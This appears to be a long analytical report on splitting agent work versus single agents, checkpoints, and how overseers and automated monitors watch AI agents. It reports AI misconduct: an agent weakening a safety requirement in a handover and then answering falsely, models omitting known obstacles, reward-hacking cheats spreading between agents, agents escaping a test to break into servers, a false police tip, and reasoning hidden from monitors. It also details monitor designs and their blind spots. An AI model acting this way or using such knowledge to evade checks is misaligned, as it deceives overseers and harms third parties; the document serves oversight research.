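Splitting at a bridge should save tokens, because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose a job has 100 steps of equal length. The second step rereads one earlier step, the third rereads two, and so on, which adds up to 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 rereadings. If a bridge divides the job in the middle, each half needs 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225. The second agent also rereads one result from the first half at each of its 50 steps, so the total is 2,500, about half as many.

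This calculation ignores compaction and assumes that someone knows where the bridges are, whereas a real system has to guess where they are before the work is done. In 22 of the 24 comparisons, the three published methods used more input tokens than the single agent.

A wrong guess can also stop the work. In one command-line task, the agents had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. The correct build settings depended on how the simulator arranged its memory, but the plan left out this connection. One agent kept changing settings that weren't causing the problem, while another kept rebuilding the game and waiting for a version that worked. Yuan and colleagues found this kind of deadlock more often when they split command-line and repository tasks. On research and everyday tasks, the more common problem was a single agent stopping before it had finished, which they attribute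 to its growing context.

Adding more agents didn't solve either problem. On everyday tasks, SAIGE scored 62.5 with a limit of two agents, 71.8 with four and 64.0 with six. It used almost twice as much input with a limit of six as with four. These tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, which would divide them into about four pieces.

The dependency account fits the scores well, but the direct evidence for it is limited. Yuan and colleagues show the detailed pattern of dependencies for only one command-line trajectory and one everyday trajectory. A stronger test would measure the dependencies in many unfamiliar tasks and use them to predict, before running either design, which would do better.

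### One agent against a team

An earlier and larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on six sets of tasks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. In the others, the agents debated one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Every design had the same tools and instructions.

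On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for one agent. One team member could study company filings while others looked at the news and the effects on operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the teams succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% for one agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stones in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to craft the wall. On software repairs, the teams scored between 44.4% and 51.1%, compared with 52.2% for one agent.

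Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. But the term for this rule in their statistical model was no longer significant once they allowed for similarities between results from the same task set. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the single agent scored above 45 on all four kinds of work, and splitting still usually helped on two of them. The scores on those two count marking-scheme items rather than completed tasks, so this isn't a strict test of the rule. Still, dependencies seem a better guide than the 45% threshold.

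A single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time on average across all six task sets. Teams whose members never saw one another's work averaged 37.0%, teams that debated 47.7%, and teams with a coordinator 46.3%. Contact between the agents therefore made up for the loss from splitting the work, but added almost nothing beyond what a single agent achieved. The single agent needed about 7 turns per task, while teams that debated or had a coordinator needed 26 to 28.

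Kim and colleagues report that teams amplified errors 17.2 times when their agents had no contact with each other and 4.4 times when they had a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by the agents' failures to coordinate. The share of failed tasks rose far less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's.

The token figures are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues say they matched total tokens across designs, yet they report almost three times as much success per token for a single agent as for the debating teams, which had nearly the same success rate. These two claims can't both refer to the same token count. The tasks were also short, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that work overnight and fill their context windows many times.

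### What a bigger budget buys

The best-known result in favour of splitting comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which did not hold the budget fixed. It describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search the web at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. In one example, the task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. The subagents found the answers, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

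Questions like this divide almost perfectly into separate tasks, because one company's board has no bearing on another's. But Anthropic also says that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and single agents about 4 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. The 90.2% therefore reflects both splitting the work and using far more tokens. In Kim and colleagues' web-search tasks, the best team succeeded 34.7% of the time and the single agent 31.8%, a far smaller difference.

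For a company with an urgent question, the distinction may not matter. A single agent can't always make good use of four times as many tokens, and searching in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But in 2025 Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for multiple agents, because it has fewer parts that agents can work on independently.

Splitting tasks also depended on good instructions. When the lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead had to give each subagent a goal, a format for its answer, advice on sources and clear limits on its task.

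### Choices that nobody wrote down

Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had raised a more general objection the day before Anthropic's article appeared. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. Even if both have read the full request, they may choose different visual styles because neither can see the other's work. Every action involves small decisions like this, and a third agent then has to combine work based on conflicting decisions. Yan advised using one agent that works through the job in order, with compaction if the context window fills up.

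His example is invented, but the tax-rounding mismatch in the invoicing job would have the same cause.

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents together. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that one arrangement worked well, in which a single agent makes all the changes while others review the work or give advice. A reviewing agent found an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin submitted, and about 58% of these bugs were severe. The reviewer worked best when it hadn't seen Devin's earlier work. Yan suggests that a reviewer with a short, clean context notices more and can question instructions that Devin had simply followed. He gives no figures for false alarms or for reviewers that shared Devin's context.

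Cognition also lets one Devin agent divide a larger job among others. This took more effort than the company expected. The managing agent gave overly detailed instructions despite having limited context on the code, and agents acted as if the others had seen the same information they had. Yan still regards large groups of agents negotiating freely as mostly a distraction. He points out that the famous many-agent demonstrations, including Cursor's web browser, all had a simple way to test for success, which most real software lacks.

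A written agreement about each piece can remove some of the hidden choices. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to use a package of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work, testing both on 64 long tasks. The agent can load the package into its own context and follow it, or start a subagent that follows it and returns only the result.

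With the original, human-written packages, loading the instructions into the main agent worked at least as well as using subagents, for every model tested. Few of these packages specified what information a piece needed or what it should return. Piriyakulkij and colleagues then produced new packages that specified both, and subagents did better, especially with smaller models. With the stronger models, subagents reduced the longest context any agent had to handle on more than 80% of tasks, but they used substantially more tokens in total.

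The new packages came from successful runs on the same tasks, so they contained a procedure already known to work. The result shows that subagents can do better when someone already knows how to divide the job. A company moving its tenth invoicing system might know this, but on its first move it would have to work out the division as it went.

### What splitting does without a check

Alibaba's LongHorizon-Harness did better than a single agent on the same Terminal-Bench tasks where Yuan and colleagues' splitting methods did worse. The two experiments used different models and harnesses, so many things could explain the difference. The harness's independent auditor is one likely explanation, and simple arithmetic shows why it could matter more than the splitting itself.

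Under the constant-failure model with a 16-hour horizon, each two-hour piece of the invoicing job succeeds 91.7% of the time, and splitting alone leaves the whole job at 50%. Now suppose that a check follows each piece and catches a share c of the failures, and that an agent redoes each rejected piece once. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, a piece ends up right in one of two ways. Either the first attempt succeeds, with probability p, or it fails, the check catches it and the second attempt succeeds, with probability (1 − p) × c × p. For n pieces, this gives:

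Chance that the whole job is right = pⁿ × [1 + c(1 − p)]ⁿ

The same check could instead run once, at the end of the unsplit job, with one attempt to redo the whole job. The job then succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × c × 0.5.

| Share of failures the check catches | Eight pieces, each checked | Whole job, checked once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 14% | 55% | 54% |
| 50% | 69% | 63% |
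| 90% | 89% | 73% |
| All | 95% | 75% |

With a good check, the split job does much better because a failure means redoing only one piece. At a 90% catch rate, agents would redo an average of about 1.2 expert-hours of work if the job is split and 7.2 if it isn't. With a check that catches only 14% of failures, splitting gains about one percentage point, and someone has to do eight checks instead of one.

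These figures rest on five generous assumptions: the pieces fail independently, a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the check never rejects a good piece, handovers lose no information, and eight correct pieces always make a correct whole. The rounding mismatch would violate the last one.

The chance of success depends heavily on the assumption about second attempts. Returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. If second attempts rescued failed pieces at that rate, a check that caught 90% of failures would raise the chance of success to 63%, rather than 89%.

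False alarms also reduce the benefit. If the check rejects a share f of good pieces, and the second attempt is kept whatever its quality, then c − f replaces c in the formula. A check that catches 90% of bad pieces and rejects 10% of good ones gives an 84% chance of success. A check that rejects good and bad pieces equally often leaves the chance at 50%, however strict it is.

Ought's film-review judges, for example, rejected nearly every false claim but also more than half of the true ones. A check with the same rates would give the invoicing job a 64% chance of success, and agents would have to redo about five of the eight pieces. This is only an illustration, since judging database work is a different task. But it shows why a high catch rate alone is weak evidence that a checkpoint works well.

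### Can splitting match the short-task rate?

Khanal and colleagues make a much stronger claim for splitting. They call it the most effective way to improve reliability, and argue that dividing a long task into short ones, each with a fresh start, raises the completion rate towards that of short tasks. DeepSeek V3's rate would rise from 79.8% to 92.9%, and Qwen3 30B's from 34.3% to 75.8%.

Their calculation divides pⁿ by pⁿ⁻¹, where p is the success rate on short tasks. The answer is p, but it is the wrong quantity. The chance of completing all n pieces is pⁿ, and the chance of completing all but the last is pⁿ⁻¹. Dividing one by the other gives the chance of completing the last piece when all the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of finishing the whole job is still pⁿ, which gets smaller with every additional piece:

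| | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on tasks of two hours or more, unsplit | 79.8% | 34.3% |
| Two short pieces, both right | 86.3% | 57.5% |
| Three short pieces, all right | 80.2% | 43.6% |
| Four short pieces, all right | 74.5% | 33.0% |

By the fourth piece, both models would do worse than they did on the unsplit tasks. A two-hour task would need at least 24 pieces, because the short tasks take a person five minutes at most. DeepSeek V3 would complete all 24 about 17% of the time, and Qwen3 30B about once in 800 attempts. Both models did far better than that on real long tasks, so a long task in this test isn't equivalent to 24 short ones in a row. The short-task rate is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether splitting would help or hurt.

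The fresh starts could still help. If an agent tends to persist with its own mistakes, a new agent with an empty context might succeed more often on the later pieces, though it would still inherit any mistakes in the files and the handover. Khanal and colleagues didn't run a split version of their tasks, so they didn't measure how much a fresh start would help.

The completion rate for the whole job could come close to the rate for short tasks if almost every failure were caught and repaired before the next piece began. MAKER's voting did this, but it relied on each move having a single right answer, and most pieces of the invoicing job don't have one.

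## What can an overseer see in each design?

Voting can't settle most pieces of the invoicing job, so someone has to find the mistakes by reading the agents' records. A split job produces a plan, a handover before each piece and a result after it. A self-managed run produces a closing report and one long record of what the agent did, including the reasoning it wrote along the way.

| Record | What it shows | What it can hide | Reading needed |
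|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended steps and their order | Missing steps, and later departures from the plan | A page or two |
| Handover | The instructions and facts the next agent received | Doubts, failed attempts and lost requirements | About a page for each piece |
| Result of one piece | Whether the piece makes sense by itself | Conflicts with other pieces | Two pages for conversion rules, far more for code |
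| Trajectory | Every action and tool result, in order | Very little, but the step that matters may be one of hundreds | Hours |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent did something, if it wrote the reason down | Any thinking that never reached the text | Hours, as part of the trajectory |
| Closing report | What the agent considers finished | Whatever the agent misjudged or left out | A minute |

If each piece of the invoicing job produced a two-page result, the accountant could read all sixteen pages in about an hour. If one agent instead did the whole job with 600 tool calls, reading its trajectory at thirty seconds per call would take five hours. The agent itself would need four hours to do the job at four times an expert's speed.

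Splitting doesn't reduce the total amount of text, though. On code repositories, the splitting methods that Yuan and colleagues tested produced between a third and a half more text than the single agent. The accountant saves time only by reading a short result instead of the work behind it. If the result looks doubtful, somebody needs the worker's trajectory, which some harnesses discard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

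### Plans, handovers and reports that mislead

A written plan is easy to read, but an agent can depart from it, or update it afterwards to match what it did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) suggests a test for written reasoning that would also suit plans. Researchers alter the text and see whether the model's output changes. If it rarely does, the text probably had little effect on the output. An overseer in the middle of a job is more likely to compare the plan with the trajectory, which again requires the five hours of reading.

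Handovers can change the job without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that was firmly instructed to keep a safety measure in place. When it passed the work to a subagent, it softened the requirement to "as appropriate". Both agents then treated the measure as optional, and the finished work left it out. The first agent told the user that the job was done without mentioning the omission, and gave a false answer when the user asked about it directly. The handover and the report each looked reasonable alone, so a reader had to compare the handover with the original instruction to spot the problem.

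An agent's closing report is the weakest record, since agents tend to overrate their own work. These reports may also be getting less complete. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles they knew about.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between reasoning and answers in much smaller models, which loop through the same internal layers several times. The researchers put a hint in the prompts and asked for a brief explanation with each answer. In several examples, the final answer got shorter and stopped mentioning the hint as the number of loops increased, but the reasoning written before the answer still mentioned it. A monitor that saw only the answers therefore had much less information.

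### Faults that no single piece contains

As with the tax-rounding mismatch, every piece of a job can pass its review while the whole is wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model that could work alone for very long periods. The company's existing controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows and can stop the session and prompt the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

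A self-managed run has an advantage for oversight because the whole sequence is in one record. In a split job, someone has to collect the records of several agents and put them in order, and some records may not exist. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI found several cases in which its monitoring covered an agent but not the new work the agent had launched.

Reviewers who check single pieces can catch some of what they would otherwise miss by also reading the plan and the neighbouring results, but this brings back some of the reading that splitting was meant to avoid.

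### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor is an automated system, usually another model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags problems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

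On hard tasks, a model may have to write its thinking down. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack but not back down, so a result from the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. Any reasoning with more steps than the stack allows therefore has to go through the text at some point. Because models learn from human writing, they mostly use that text as people would, and people can read it.

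On easier tasks, monitoring depends on the model's habit of writing down thoughts that it could have kept internal. This habit has been useful because models that exploited flaws in their tests often said so in their reasoning, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". But the habit can change, and reasoning that shows no misbehavior on an easy task is weak evidence that a model is behaving well. Even on hard tasks, the argument from structure implies only that some of the thinking must appear in the text. The part an overseer cares about may be missing, and some harmful actions take little thought.

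Several measurements suggest that reading an agent's reasoning makes misbehaviour much easier to catch. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls reading the reasoning potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Blockchain News cites 2025 research in which monitors caught 95% of misbehaviour from reasoning and 60% from final outputs. In tests from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra looked for sabotage in records of other agents' work, without writing any reasoning of its own. It caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read the agents' reasoning and actions, and 54% when it could read only their actions. GPT-5.5's results were almost the same. The tests allowed false alarms on 1.5% of innocent records in both conditions.

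If sabotage is rare, people still have to sort through many false alarms, even when a monitor catches 99% of it. Suppose a company monitors a million runs and one in a thousand contains sabotage. A monitor that sees the reasoning as well as the actions catches 990 of the 1,000 bad runs and raises 14,985 false alarms, so about one alert in 16 is real. A monitor that sees only the actions catches 540, and about one alert in 29 is real.

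The monitor also has to be capable enough to catch the agent it watches. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its prototype test, in which an agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, and a second model tries to detect the secret task. Detection depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. A cheap monitor that works well this year may therefore do badly when the company upgrades its agents.

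Korbak and colleagues warned that training could make reasoning less readable. Reinforcement learning on results does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning clear to people, and researchers are developing models that do more of their reasoning internally. Rewarding the reasoning directly is also risky, because a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good but does not reflect how it reached its answer.

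That warning complicates the case for process supervision, but Korbak and colleagues left the question open because judging steps might also make models reason more safely. Much of the conflict disappears if people judge only what a step produces. The accountant can reject a bad conversion rule without anyone rewarding or penalising the thoughts that led to it.

### How much can a model do without writing?

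An overseer can rely on the argument from structure only for tasks too long for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers estimate this limit much as METR estimates ordinary time horizons, but the model must answer without writing any reasoning first. GPT-5.5's 50% horizon on such tests was about three minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour.

GPT-6 Astra did so well on the same tests in September 2026 that the method stopped working properly. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, and there were too few longer tasks to show where it would begin to fail. The estimate depends heavily on how one deals with this:

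| Treatment of the 31 sets with very short answers | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the results as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary sets of tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all scored zero | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the sets where results hardly varied | 9 minutes |

The researchers' best guess for Astra's horizon was 15 to 40 minutes. One critic objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on the longer tasks, so the true figure could be higher. Another comparison suggests a lower figure: among the 16 sets that gave usable separate estimates, the typical horizon was only two or three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. Astra's horizon also varied widely, from about 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle to over two hours on spotting sabotage from actions alone. With the imaginary tasks included, its 80% horizon was only about a minute and a half.

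The raw scores show the progress more clearly. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 39% of competition mathematics questions correctly and Astra answered 77%. On questions that required following a chain of up to ten facts, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%.

A person who can think for 20 minutes without notes can plan a lot, including what to leave out of a report. Similarly, as a model becomes able to do longer tasks without writing out its reasoning, it can leave more of its planning out of the text an overseer reads. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore argues that developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning must also establish which dangerous things it can do without writing out its reasoning.

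An agent on a long job still has to write some things down. A detailed plan that has to survive compaction must be in the summary, the notes or the files. In a split job, only the handover and the files pass from one worker to the next, so very little text can carry a plan across several pieces. This is a point in favour of splitting, though it is inferred from how the systems work, not measured. An agent might also reach the same conclusion separately in each piece, without carrying anything over.

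Newer models can also control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI once found that its reasoning models struggled to do this, even when they knew about the monitoring, and considered the risk low. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra changed its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of such cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In some tests, Astra wrote much less reasoning when it knew that a monitor would read it.

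Astra also triggered about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. It may well have behaved better, but a model could also trigger fewer flags because its reasoning is harder to monitor, and an overseer can't distinguish between these explanations using only the number of flags.

### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents that share their work can pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. Every agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault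 or submitting code that failed the test, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier code, with labels showing what the system had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat gave little protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, labeled as rejected. Of the 172 agents that then saw it, 59 cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that honest work couldn't pass. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

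Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In the three rounds after cheating first spread, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, a warning's effect depended heavily on its timing. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

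Cheating carried over less when a new agent started with a fresh context. When the same agent went on to a new problem in one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This favours harnesses that pass on only a short handover. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and wants to know whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

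The rates probably don't carry over to ordinary work, where honest code can usually pass the tests. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, the experiments show why inspecting agents one at a time isn't enough. Agents often wrote that they were copying the cheat because the team had accepted it, so an overseer would also have to check the shared record to find where the cheating began.

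### How laboratories monitor agents automatically

No one could read all this, so laboratories use models to read most of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI explained the system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system runs cheap checks on a lot of activity and expensive ones on the few cases that look suspicious.

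Small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. Whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest, goes to a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate a test. Internal coding agents skip the classifiers, and this model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever they compact their context. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

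If the reader flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened from transcripts of the monitored agent's different context windows. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcripts with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation, so the investigation doesn't rely only on the monitored agent's own account. Urgent alerts typically reach a person within 15 minutes, and some can pause the work automatically.

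The 5% sample is more likely to catch common problems than rare ones. If the classifiers always miss a certain kind of misconduct, each case has only a 5% chance of being sampled. The chance of sampling at least one of n cases is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 90% at 45 cases. The later stages must then recognise the misconduct in the sampled case. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI couldn't yet say with confidence how much its monitor for internal agents missed in open-ended real work.

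OpenAI has also seen models keep exploiting flaws in their training tasks while hiding this in their reasoning. To avoid teaching models to hide misconduct, it leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training run. This protects the reasoning as a record of what the model did, but the flag itself doesn't discourage the misconduct.

A company using OpenAI's models for its invoicing would get less than this, because the external version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the system supports it, the monitor can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Because the monitor looks for misconduct, it wouldn't flag an honest mistake in the rule for part-payments, so the accountant would still have to read the rule.

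### Weeks between an act and its discovery

A complete record helps only if a person or program reads it. In July 2026, agents running an OpenAI research model escaped from a closed test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the October post, notes that this began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running. OpenAI later replayed the agents' behaviour through its improved system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI ran that test itself, on an incident it already knew about, so a real case from September is better evidence. A model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later.

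Anthropic took much longer to find some of its own cases. It began reviewing the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, stopped all such evaluations the same day, and found incidents going back to April. Further searches turned up actions outside cybersecurity, which the company reported on 9 October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one of them. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the police learned of the incident only in the week of the announcement. They had treated the tip as spam, so it did little damage,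 but they called the delay unacceptable.

A monitor looking for bad intentions might have missed the tip even if it had read the transcript at the time. To Anthropic, Claude seemed to be making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. In its review of the more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent with a mistaken belief like that can write innocent reasoning while doing something harmful, so a reader has to know the true situation to see the problem.

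Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's tool call before it runs if the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier also ends the task and alerts a person. The police tip was a different kind of case, because that agent was supposed to use live web pages. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

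## Do people catch errors at checkpoints, and where should checkpoints go?

In the eight-piece version of the invoicing job, the accountant approves each result before the next piece begins. The wait is worthwhile only if the accountant notices errors. Most of the large-scale evidence on whether people catch errors comes from a much smaller kind of checkpoint, a coding agent's request for permission to run a command.

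### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In a study reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved. Only 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic also tried the same commands on the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which a model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

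Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. Testers blocked only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, and the classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Researchers call this approval fatigue, and it is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies from 2010 and 2012 in which few people read the permission screens for new apps, and people accepted consent forms that looked like familiar boilerplate. An agent's prompts take more effort to review because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, a conscientious approver has to remember the agent's goal,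 its plan and everything it has done so far, and work out what the next action might lead to.

In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the low rate doesn't prove carelessness. But many users also turn off some or all of the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

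The experiment has limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were working on somebody else's code and would have lost nothing if a file was deleted, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew about the evaluation, which could have made them more careful. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so the comparison can't show how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked a harmless one.

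Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own setting, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people do engage with a readable proposal when one arrives only occasionally, which is encouraging for anyone designing larger checkpoints. But a rejection doesn't prove that the user caught an error, since they may have preferred another approach, wanted more detail or changed their mind. The figure also doesn't show how many faulty plans people approved.

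### What automated approval covers

Auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review and undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and new subagents go to the classifier. A quick filter first allows or flags each action, leaning towards blocking. The model then checks any flagged action again, this time with written reasoning.

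The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. In a separate test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine, which is too few to give a precise rate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to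 let it overwrite the project's history.

A person who has to answer fewer prompts may also answer them better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modelling that a system that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires. As a rough illustration based on the testers' results, suppose the invoicing agent asks permission for each of its 600 tool calls, and the user stops 17% of dangerous calls during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. A dangerous call at a random point in the job then has a 6% chance of being stopped. If the user saw only what the quick filter flagged, there would be about 51 prompts, and the chance would rise to about 16%, which is still a poor safeguard.

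Several companies have drawn similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants people to review only the more consequential or uncertain actions, and that Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

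Like OpenAI's monitor for misconduct, though, the classifier wouldn't catch an honest mistake in the rule for part-payments. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, and the agent can edit project files without the classifier's approval.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People also supervise agents by watching them and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changed with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared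 with about 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions may have risen partly because users who turn off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to object, instead of objecting at the next prompt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder jobs.

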